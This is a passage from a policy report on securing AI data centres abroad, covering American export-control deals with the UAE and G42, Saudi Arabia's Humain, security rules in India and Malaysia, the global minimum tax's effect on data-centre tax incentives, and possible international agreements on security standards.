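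Confidential computing could help by keeping a model's weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, so that the people who run the data centre never handle a readable copy. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial versions do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. This limits their use against a host government, which can get physical access to every chip on its territory.

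The chips can also leave the country. The researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2024 that a host that wanted to help China would not have to ship them, because it could train models itself and send those. Finally, an enemy can destroy the site. Each of these threats needs its own defence, because counting chips will reveal a missing rack but not a copied model, and encryption will not protect a site from a missile.

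### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study proposed five security levels for model weights and defined each by the attackers that it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Guarded buildings, a limited number of monitored copies of the weights |
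| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The limit on outgoing data at level four can work even after an attacker has got in. For example, copying two terabytes of model weights takes 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but more than 18 days if the hardware lets out only 10 megabits a second. The lower rate gives the operator time to notice and is still enough to send about 200,000 English words a second. A site that serves millions of users or produces video would need a much higher limit. Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed thought such limits very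 useful and nearly harmless, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive.

They disagreed more about the top two levels. Some believed that the level-three measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore useful for measuring security, but meeting one does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

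In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level five. It has since become more hopeful, at least about sites that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, sets out a design for purpose-built level-five facilities. Training sites are harder to isolate because they are larger and more people work with the models there.

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029. In their draft, they prepare for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion, and concentrate on measures that companies cannot add at short notice, such as shielded buildings and secure chips. A site that a host country approves today will probably open at about the time these protections are supposed to be ready. If the site's design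 leaves them out, the operator may have to rebuild.

Ordinary security certificates provide little evidence that a data centre can protect its chips and AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that engineers save in case a run fails. Because these copies are portable, one may be as useful to a thief as the finished weights.

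The American standards agency NIST is working on this gap. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), analyses the threats and offers basic recommendations. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for level three and on a government framework for AI data-centre security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a common standard would let governments write security requirements into their export rules. Until there is one, Washington has to negotiate conditions case by case.

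### What G42 gave up

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment (Fortune, 2023). American controls had just cut off the Gulf's supply of Nvidia's best chips. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Chinese firms then offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. G42 could probably have got Chinese technology on easier terms, but it wanted American chips.

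Xiao later said that G42 had also sold all its Chinese investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites a Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund. The Democrats' report, which is partisan, treats the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China. Because the fund stayed within Abu Dhabi, it is unclear how much influence G42's backers kept.

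In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. Even so, Microsoft was still waiting for licences for some of the components in mid-September, according to Transformer.

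The May 2025 framework promised far more. According to the Senate Democrats' report, its preliminary terms allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At the earlier figure of roughly $55,000 of hardware per Blackwell chip, that is about $27 billion of equipment a year. If the UAE built its whole five-gigawatt campus, its promise to finance equal capacity in the United States could cost about $220 billion.

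The first approval, in November 2025, was much smaller. The Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain buy what appears to have been 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calculates that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It adds that the department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. American officials were therefore already negotiating over investment and security together.

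G42 made another security promise in February 2026, when it agreed to build what it calls a common operating picture, a system that would let American officials check where its chips are and who is using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system was "unprecedented", according to TNW.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS then changed the UAE's status in the export-control system, rather than issuing another licence, with a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

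The rule first moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies, and out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. This makes it easier to export drones, satellites and some military goods to the UAE.

The move alone would also have ended enforcement of chip licence requirements for the whole UAE, because BIS was then enforcing them mainly for countries in the more restricted groups. BIS therefore wrote an exception, under which advanced chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

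| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None stated |
| MGX, the state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | Does not apply |
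| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Does not apply |

State-owned companies do not count as government agencies, so they have to apply like anyone else. The Commerce Secretary must decide on a request within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

The rule does not limit how many chips a listed company can buy. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, which would reduce paperwork only slightly. But each of those applications would have given BIS a chance to attach or tighten conditions.

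G42 and Core42 keep their approval after 6 April 2027 only if they become US companies by then or BIS renews the approval. Law firms have reported different dates. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives 10 April, but the rule sets the date at 6 April, 270 days after it took effect.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not explain what becoming a US company means. It could mean registering a new company in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares to Americans. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. American owners would make the company easier to hold to account in an American court, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE's government controls the police, the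 power supply and the border.

The rule's treatment of MGX has attracted the most political criticism. The promise of favourable review appears in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a licence for each transaction. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, to pay for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

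The Senate Democrats' report, which predates the rule, also describes how interests linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty in January 2025. It argues that such deals may have bought favourable policy. Helberg rejected this, saying the United States wanted to export the chips anyway. The timing raises a fair question about conflicts of interest, but it does not show that the deal caused the policy. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

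### Which security conditions are public

Most public information about security in G42's data centres comes from the company. G42 says that its advanced American chips will run in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation of regulated equipment. The company also intends to verify the chips' location and track their use cryptographically. In a press release carried by Medianet (2025), G42 adds that the environment is approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

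These measures are sensible, and several resemble those in RAND's second and third levels. But G42 does not say which level it meets, and some of what it describes is only planned. It also says its controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that catalogue as a starting point but finds that it needs additions for AI training. A customer who wanted to keep valuable weights in Abu Dhabi would need to see test results as well as a list of controls.

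The unpublished documents include the conditions of the November 2025 licences, which the Commerce Department described only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The public also cannot read the full agreement behind Microsoft's investment or the reports of any inspections. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* found soon after the May 2025 deals that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial details and might not have settled them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of cameras and guards would help an attacker. But a government can publish the security level a site must meet and the name of its auditor without making a break-in easier.

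The July rule contains no security conditions specific to data centres. According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips without the conditions that Commerce attached to earlier shipments, and the United States has less visibility into Emirati sites and less legal authority over them. Morgan Lewis expects G42's existing security system to shape what American officials want from other companies in the region. Both may be right, because officials can still expect security measures that the law no longer requires, though these expectations are much harder to enforce.

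Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company is one of the main beneficiaries, but there is a plausible case for his claim. G42 has to apply again in 2027 and BIS considers an applicant's compliance record, so G42 has a lot to lose if it behaves badly before then.

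BIS has since closed part of the gap. Just Security warned in August that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese customers' use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were licence conditions. The November 2026 rule covers such rentals through a separate end-use control, described by Morrison Foerster, and companies on the UAE list are not exempt from end-use controls. G42 should therefore need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 300 GB200 chips. Smaller rentals may now be lawful even if the earlier licences forbade them, and the new control does not protect model weights.

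### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia received the same first approval as the UAE, but the July rule that eased licensing for the UAE did not include it, so every new chip order from Humain still needs a licence. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain were about 6 percent of the 600,000 it had spoken of over three years. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. At Just Security's figure of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the 2030 target alone would require about 665,000 chips.

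BIS will therefore have many more chances to set conditions for Saudi data centres, at least in principle. Humain received some of its chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

The difference between the two countries could reflect security concerns. Semafor describes the UAE as relying entirely on American chips for its new campus, while Saudi Arabia has kept warmer ties to Chinese firms. But Transformer reported that Saudi Arabia had also taken steps by late 2024 to limit its work with Chinese companies. The UAE gave the United States more help in the war with Iran and has pledged larger investments. With only two countries to compare and several differences between them, it is hard to tell which difference was decisive.

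Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment. If Washington agrees without asking for stronger security, hosts will in effect compete for exemptions from American conditions. The same rivalry could raise standards if Washington requires better security in return.

### What India and Malaysia require of operators

India's most relevant rules are the directions that CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team, issued in April 2022. They require data centres and cloud companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them and to keep system logs for 180 days. Companies must also keep customers' verified names and contact details for at least five years after the customers leave. These customer records could help to trace someone who rented chips under a false name, although the directions deal with cybersecurity in general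 and not with AI.

Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 applies to organisations that the government designates as running critical information infrastructure. They must assess their risks every year, pay for an audit at least every two years and report incidents. A data centre, including any new site in Johor, has these duties only if its operator has been designated.

Neither country's rules set a standard for model weights, nor do the conditions attached to India's tax holiday.

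American pressure may widen the difference between Malaysia and India. BIS can attach security conditions to the chip licences that Malaysian-owned data centres now need, as it did for G42, but it can't do this for Indian-owned data centres that need no licence. India could end up with weaker outside checks because Washington considers it less of a smuggling risk, even though its data centres might be just as attractive to thieves.

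The companies have the strongest reason to protect weights in both countries. A developer can send only its older models abroad, or insist on using its own guards and software there. These measures work when a company like Google controls the site, but less well when a developer rents space from a local operator or when India's tax rules discourage it from controlling the servers too closely.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

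RAND's levels do not cover security against military attack, but data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles in the war with Iran. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in the two countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in August. After a ceasefire collapsed in the summer, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. In a video, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

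Gulf governments had hoped that American data centres would make such attacks less likely or bring American protection. Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in an article that Semafor published shortly before the war, though the article described the idea as untested. The presence of American companies did not deter Iran and may have made the data centres more attractive targets.

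Protecting against theft can conflict with protecting against bombing. To prevent theft, a developer should keep as few copies of the weights as possible, in isolated places. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues confines each area that holds sensitive weights to a single facility. But a service needs spare capacity elsewhere, and a second copy of the model to run on it, to survive a missile strike. The developer can keep that copy in its home country, so an attack need not destroy the model, but local customers lose their service and the operator loses the chips.

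The strikes may make it harder to recruit staff, as well as raising building and insurance costs, as in the Carnegie model's war scenarios. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Foreign specialists can leave when the country is attacked, and replacements hired in a hurry are harder to vet, which increases the risk from insiders.

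Satellite images suggest that work on Stargate UAE is still moving forward, though the war has almost certainly slowed it. Gulf investors are also diversifying, and MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris.

The war helped the UAE get access to chips. In its July rule, four months after the first strikes, Washington praised the country's "key role" in the American operation against Iran. It removed the need for licences while the danger was still recent, although the usual security reasoning would call for stricter conditions or fewer chips at a site within missile range.

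### Did Washington raise standards or relax them?

The evidence up to February 2026 mostly suggests that American pressure raised standards. G42 had bought Huawei equipment, and Chinese suppliers were offering technology with few restrictions. G42 then removed the equipment, let Microsoft audit the company and agreed to let American officials monitor its chips. The UAE probably would not have invited such monitoring if it had not needed the chips. In September 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* similarly presented the deals as a chance to align Gulf technology with American goals despite the risks.

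The July rule is better evidence for the opposite view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), justifies the change by citing the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's support in the war. It also mentions the UAE's commitment to prevent the misuse of American technology, but it describes only an investment pledge as reaffirmed. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise presents the rule as a boost to relations and a source of revenue for American companies. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China.

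The Just Security article and the Carnegie model share two authors. The model is part of a study that argues for more data centres in democracies, so both authors start from a sceptical position. But the article's main factual point is easy to check. The rule lists who can buy chips without a licence but does not specify how those buyers must protect a data centre.

A defender of the rule could reply that G42 had already made security promises and that Washington was rewarding a good record. BIS points out that it has an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with the local authorities. The reward would be easier to defend if BIS had published evidence of that record or made continued monitoring a condition of staying on the list.

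The two views mostly describe different periods. The United States used its control of chips to get better security from G42. It then gave up much of that control for reasons more to do with alliance and investment. There is little sign that competition from another host forced either change. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia wanted the same chips, but the UAE does not seem to have won its new status by offering looser rules than they did.

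The decision on renewing G42's approval in April 2027 will show how much weight BIS still gives to security. BIS could base renewal on independent inspections, or it could consider only whether the company has American owners. G42 could also publish an audit before then. If G42 lets the monitoring system lapse once its access to chips is secure, the earlier improvements will look like concessions made to get the chips rather than a standard that the UAE adopted.

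## The global minimum tax as a limit on tax incentives

Most of the main states bidding for AI data centres have already accepted the global minimum tax, which limits the tax incentives they can offer. Under its rules, a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent on its profits in each country. Governments negotiated the tax to curb a race to the bottom in corporate tax, and it is now in force in dozens of countries. But data centres often owe much less than 15 percent, and since January 2026 the rules have been weaker for American groups, which own most of the world's AI compute.

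### Who collects the missing tax

A group's effective tax rate in a country is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. If the rate is below 15 percent, the group owes a top-up tax for the difference. The calculation covers everything the group does in that country, so a heavily taxed sales office can partly make up for an untaxed data centre.

The host country has the first claim on the top-up, if it has a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

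Suppose a Japanese company earns $100 million in a country that has given it a full tax holiday. Leaving exclusions aside, it owes $15 million under the global minimum tax. If the host has no top-up tax, Japan collects the $15 million, and the company is no better off than if the host had charged 15 percent. In the earlier two-host example, p for such a tax holiday would be close to zero.

No country has to adopt these rules. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) describes them as a "common approach", meaning that members of the negotiating forum may stay out but must accept that others apply them. But staying out can be expensive. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* explains that dozens of countries quickly introduced domestic top-up taxes to get first claim on the revenue. Ireland, long known for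 low corporate tax, expects €5 billion from the 15 percent rate next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

### Why a data centre can owe less than 15 percent

The top-up applies only to profit above an exclusion, which is a percentage of the group's payroll and tangible assets in the country. OECD Pillars' *Substance-Based Income Exclusion*, a guide from a tax information site, says the exclusion exists because staff and equipment indicate real activity and companies are less likely to move them just to avoid tax. The percentage for tangible assets started at 8 percent in 2023, is 7.4 percent for 2026, and will fall in steps to 5 percent in 2033.

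Chips and buildings make up most of the cost of a data centre, so its exclusion is large. Payroll adds little, since 100 people earning $100,000 each would raise the exclusion by less than $1 million. The table shows a site with $4 billion of tangible assets and $500 million of annual profit, in a host that charges no other corporate tax.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit | 500.0 |
| Exclusion, 7.4 percent of $4 billion | 296.0 |
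| Profit subject to the top-up | 204.0 |
| **Top-up tax at 15 percent** | **30.6** |

The tax is 6.1 percent of the profit. A full 15 percent would have been $75 million, so the tax holiday keeps more than half of its value.

A more profitable site would lose more of the benefit. With the same assets and a profit of $1.5 billion, the top-up would be $180.6 million, or 12 percent of profit. In the Carnegie model, a site of about this size earns nearly $200 million a month in revenue at first, so the higher profit may be more realistic during a shortage of computing power. The exclusion also shrinks as the company writes off its chips, and rises again when it buys new ones. If the assets had fallen to $2 billion, the tax on a $500 million profit would be $52.8 million.

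The effect of the minimum tax also depends on how a group divides its profit between countries. Suppose a cloud company's Thai subsidiary runs the data centre and charges its parent its costs plus 15 percent. With costs of $800 million a year, the subsidiary would earn $120 million, well below the $296 million exclusion, so the minimum tax would not reduce the benefit of a Thai tax holiday on that profit. The rest of the profit would belong to the parent and be tested under the minimum tax rules in the parent's own country.

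According to OECD Pillars, property that a company holds for lease does not count towards its exclusion, though the tenant can count its right to use the property. A developer that leases out a finished data centre may therefore get less protection than one that runs its own. A company that rents out chips by the hour could be harder to classify, because its customer may be leasing a machine or buying a service.

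### The exemption for American groups

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced an agreement among 147 countries and territories on a "side-by-side" system. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces it to a deal the G7 made in June 2025, on the grounds that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, a group with an American parent can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but it still has to pay a host country's domestic top-up tax. In January the United States was the only country whose groups qualified, according to RSM, an accounting network.

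If Microsoft ran an untaxed data centre in a host without a top-up tax, neither Japan nor Germany could now collect the missing tax, but the United States might. FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for tax transparency, puts the US minimum tax on foreign profits at 12.6 to 14 percent. The US tax doesn't exclude a share of tangible assets, but it is calculated on a company's foreign profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can make up for a tax holiday in another.

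The next table applies the US tax to the same $500 million of data-centre profit. It compares a company that has no other foreign profit with one that also earns $500 million in a country with a 28 percent tax rate. The United States gives credit for 90 percent of foreign tax. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out complications such as the allocation of interest costs.

| Company's other foreign profit | Host has a top-up tax? | Host collects | United States collects | Total |
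|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| None | Yes | 30.6 | 35.5 | 66.1 |
| $500 million, taxed at 28 percent | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 million, taxed at 28 percent | Yes | 30.6 | 0 | 30.6 |

A host without a top-up tax gives up $30.6 million, most of it to the US Treasury, and saves the first company only about $3 million. But it can offer the second company a tax rate of zero. That company would save $30.6 million a year, which over twelve years is worth about $257 million at the Carnegie model's discount rate, slightly more than the cost of a four-month delay.

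It is unclear which company the hyperscalers resemble more. According to the Tax Policy Center's *How does the OBBBA reform US international taxation* (2026), companies with substantial tangible assets in low-tax countries are among those more likely to face higher US taxes after a 2025 reform. Building data centres in such countries would make a company more likely to face that increase.

A host could now be tempted to scrap its top-up tax to attract American companies. It can't exempt them alone, because the OECD recognises a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike. If the host abolished the tax, other governments could collect top-up tax from its Japanese or European investors, but that is a weak deterrent for a host whose investors are nearly all American. The countries behind the agreement plan to finish reviewing by 2029 whether profits are moving to low-tax countries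 without top-up taxes.

The separate tax that President Trump threatened in November could cost a company far more than any amount in the table. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. If leased centres were exempt, these companies could avoid the tax by leasing foreign sites from local owners.

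### Which hosts have a top-up tax

Of the seven Asian and Gulf hosts in the table, only India had no minimum tax in law at the start of 2026.

| Host | Domestic top-up tax | Effect on tax offers |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Since January 2024 | Takes back part of the four-year exemption and the reduced rates that follow |
| UAE | Since January 2025 | Adds up to 6 percentage points to the general 9 percent rate |
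| Thailand | Since January 2025 | Takes back part of a tax holiday |
| Indonesia | Since January 2025 | Takes back part of a tax holiday |
| Malaysia | Since January 2025 | Limits the extra deduction for capital spending, perhaps less severely |
| Singapore | Since January 2025 | Tops up special rates below 15 percent |
| India | None as of January 2026 | No Indian top-up on exempt profit |

Nagraj (2025) reports in *UAE's top-up tax on large multinational companies is given 'transitional qualified status'* that the UAE's tax has the usual revenue threshold. EY (2025) reports that the OECD has also recognised the income inclusion rules of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. These four countries can therefore tax their own multinationals' lightly taxed profits abroad as well as foreign companies' profits within their borders. *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global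 minimum tax* (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026) describes the procedures Indonesia has since set up for registration, filing and enforcement.

Before the 2026 budget, BDO India's *Direct Tax Alert* said that India was still discussing and preparing its rules. In May, the tax blogger Duggal (2026) still treated India's response to the American exemption as an open question.

India's tax holiday probably falls largely outside the minimum tax even without this gap. The Indian operator already pays about 25 percent on its profit, and if the exempt foreign cloud company has no taxable presence in India, the rules count its profit in its home country. An Irish cloud company would still face Ireland's 15 percent minimum, for example, and an American one would still owe US tax.

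The result changes if the foreign company does have a taxable presence in India under the minimum tax rules. In the earlier example, the Indian subsidiary paid 3.78 rupees of tax on a profit of 15, and India might have attributed another 30 rupees of profit to its parent. If those 30 untaxed rupees counted as Indian profit under the rules, the group's effective rate there would be 3.78 divided by 45, or 8.4 percent. A top-up would then be due, though no foreign government could collect it under the minimum tax from a group with an American parent. A company that used an unrelated operator's data centre would also have hardly any exclusion, because it cannot own the infrastructure under the terms of the tax holiday.

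### Offers that the minimum tax does not limit

The minimum tax applies to corporate profits, so it does not stop a government from waiving sales tax, import duty or electricity duty, or from selling land cheaply. Most of Andhra Pradesh's package for Google consists of such measures. Brazil's cuts in equipment taxes and American states' sales tax exemptions also fall outside the minimum tax.

A host can even collect the top-up and return it to the company. If it pays the company in the worked example a grant of $36 million, the profit rises to $536 million and the top-up to $36 million. The host's income and spending cancel out, and the company keeps the full value of its tax holiday. An electricity discount would work just as well. A 100-megawatt site that draws 125 megawatts with cooling uses about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so a discount of 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour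 is worth about $36 million.

The OECD forbids benefits that are tied to the minimum tax, and a host that provides them can lose recognition for its top-up tax. The OECD is still developing guidance on how to identify such benefits. A refund for companies that pay the top-up would be easy to spot, but a low electricity price that a government had offered before the tax existed would be much harder to object to.

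The January agreement also gave better treatment to tax incentives based on spending or physical output. These incentives must be generally available, and Mondaq's *Pillar Two substance based tax incentives safe harbour* says that incentives based on income do not qualify. A company can treat a qualifying incentive as tax paid, up to a cap that is usually 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater.

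Data centres benefit from this cap because chips lose value quickly. If the site in the example writes off $3 billion of chips over five years and $1 billion of buildings over twenty, its depreciation is $650 million a year and its cap is about $35.8 million. That counts as an effective rate of 7.15 percent and leaves a top-up rate of 7.85 percent. The top-up tax on $204 million is $16 million, about half of what the company would owe under an ordinary tax holiday.

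Malaysia's deduction for capital spending may qualify, since it limits a company's untaxed profit in proportion to what the company spends. But it would fail the test of general availability if officials have real discretion over who gets it. A Thai or Indonesian tax holiday based on income would not qualify, so both countries have a reason to redesign their offers. The change has some merit, because a credit for spending rewards investment, while a tax holiday is worth most to a company that would have made a large profit anyway.

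### Results so far

The minimum tax seems to have raised what companies pay without reducing investment. The OECD compared companies just above and below the €750 million threshold in 2024, the first year of the rules (Thomas, Reuters, July 2026). Effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points among the larger companies, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment.

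These results cover whole groups, so they do not show whether a company moved a project from one host to another. They also predate the American exemption and cover only one year, which is short for decisions about data centres.

The tax has raised less than the OECD once predicted. The OECD estimates that it raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* compares this with an earlier forecast of 6.5 to 8.1 percent and argues that the costs are large for so little revenue. The criticism of the forecasts is fair, but a first year with many countries missing is a poor guide to the final total. Low revenue is also weaker evidence against this tax because it is partly meant to stop governments from offering rates below 15 percent.

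### Lessons for safety and security rules

The tax spread because a government that stayed out could lose revenue to one that joined. Other countries have no equivalent revenue to collect when a host drops background checks or stops inspecting its data centres. An agreement on those standards would need some other penalty, such as the loss of chips or customers. The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese customers already works somewhat like this.

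A minimum standard also has to be measurable. Tax inspectors can calculate an effective rate from company accounts, though the rules for doing so take hundreds of pages. Governments can count chips or check whether an operator reports break-ins, but inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether a site is secure enough to hold a leading model's weights.

The tax was also slow to take effect. Governments agreed on it in October 2021, and most early adopters began to apply it in 2024. A host can approve and open a data centre in less time than that.

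The American exemption is the most worrying precedent for an agreement on AI safety. The United States, which has the most important companies, accepted a minimum tax on other countries' groups and then had its own groups exempted from two of the three taxes. It could ask for a similar exemption from safety rules, and BIS has already exempted American companies from its new licence requirement in Southeast Asia and Brazil. The minimum tax still applies to American data centres abroad, mainly because host countries kept the right to tax every company on their territory. A safety agreement could similarly protect hosts' right to inspect every data centre.

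## Agreements that could hold standards up

An agreement on AI safety, export control or security needs a penalty for hosts that break it, most obviously the loss of AI chips. It also needs someone to write the standard, someone to check that hosts meet it, and a reason for host governments to accept the standard and the checks.

### Refusing chips to a lax host

In the earlier example of two hosts, one that lowered its standard alone was sure to win and got 80, while two that held firm could expect 50 each. Now suppose that Washington refuses chips to a lax host with probability q, and that a refused host gets nothing. Lowering the standard alone then pays

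(1 − q) × 80,

which is less than 50 if q is above 0.375. The United States would not have to catch every lax host. Catching two in five would be enough.

A smaller risk of refusal is enough to deter a host when lowering the standard does less to help it win. If laxity raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to only 70 percent, a refusal risk of 11 percent deters it. The risk must be higher when the harm falls on other countries. A host that is sure to win by being lax, and bears a harm of only 2, keeps the standard only if the refusal risk, q, is above 0.49. Tolerance of smuggling is therefore one of the harder things to deter.

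A host whose rival has already lowered its standard loses the contest if it holds firm, and it gains nothing from the rival being refused chips if the project then disappears. If the project instead passes to the host that held firm, then at q = 0.4 holding firm is worth 40, while lowering its standard too is worth at most about 34. A supplier that wants to stop a race already under way should therefore promise the refused chips to hosts that kept their standards.

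Refusals also have to depend on whether the host meets the standard. Suppose a host that meets it still has a 20 percent chance of refusal, perhaps because of a tariff dispute. Holding firm is then worth only 40, and q has to exceed 0.5. If that chance is 40 percent, q has to exceed 0.625. And if hosts expect Washington to drop half of its refusals in later trade deals, Washington would have to threaten refusal with a probability of at least 75 percent to get the effect of 37.5 percent.

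### Licences that change with trade talks

American licensing has not been predictable enough to work this way. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from controls that countries coordinated to controls that governments impose alone and even negotiate in trade deals. In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS was considering a rule that would base licensing on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the agency withdrew the proposal before formally issuing it. In June the administration used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later.

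Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, attribute the instability of the controls to companies' financial incentives. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, so technology companies had good reason not to anger it. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19 percent. Meanwhile, Chinese orders had grown to more than a fifth of sales at companies such as Nvidia, which lobbied hard against the controls. Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales.

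Tax credits might well reduce the lobbying, but they would not stop a president from trading away an export control for a concession from Beijing. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule during trade talks with China suggests this risk is real.

Negotiating licences with the hosts is another way to make them more predictable. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers without their agreement. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this could drive countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia towards an alternative set of AI technologies led by China. China is short of chips, so the warning is more convincing for models than for hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a more durable version of the tiers, perhaps negotiated with allies. It would give partners a stake in shared standards, for example on data-centre security.

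A useful agreement would state what security level a site must meet, who inspects it and how many chips the host can expect in return. Hosts would have a reason to join because they could plan around these terms. The Malaysian and Thai governments could also ask for their own well-run firms to be exempt from individual licences, an exemption that the November 2026 rule gives only to American companies.

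Inspection would be the weak point because BIS has so few export control officers abroad. BIS would have to rely on local inspectors or independent auditors, and it would need the right to check their work. The UAE has shown that a host will accept American monitoring in return for chips. The July 2026 rule did not make that monitoring a written condition of the UAE's continued supply, which shows why an agreement should.

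### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed that many governments make trade depend on a common test, instead of leaving the decision to one supplier. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. As GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains, the organization would check whether each country's regulatory system met international standards. Members could refuse AI products from uncertified countries and refuse to send them specialised hardware.

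To be certified, a country might have to apply both refusals itself. Each new member would then make staying out more expensive, much as each country that adopted the global minimum tax gave others a reason to follow.

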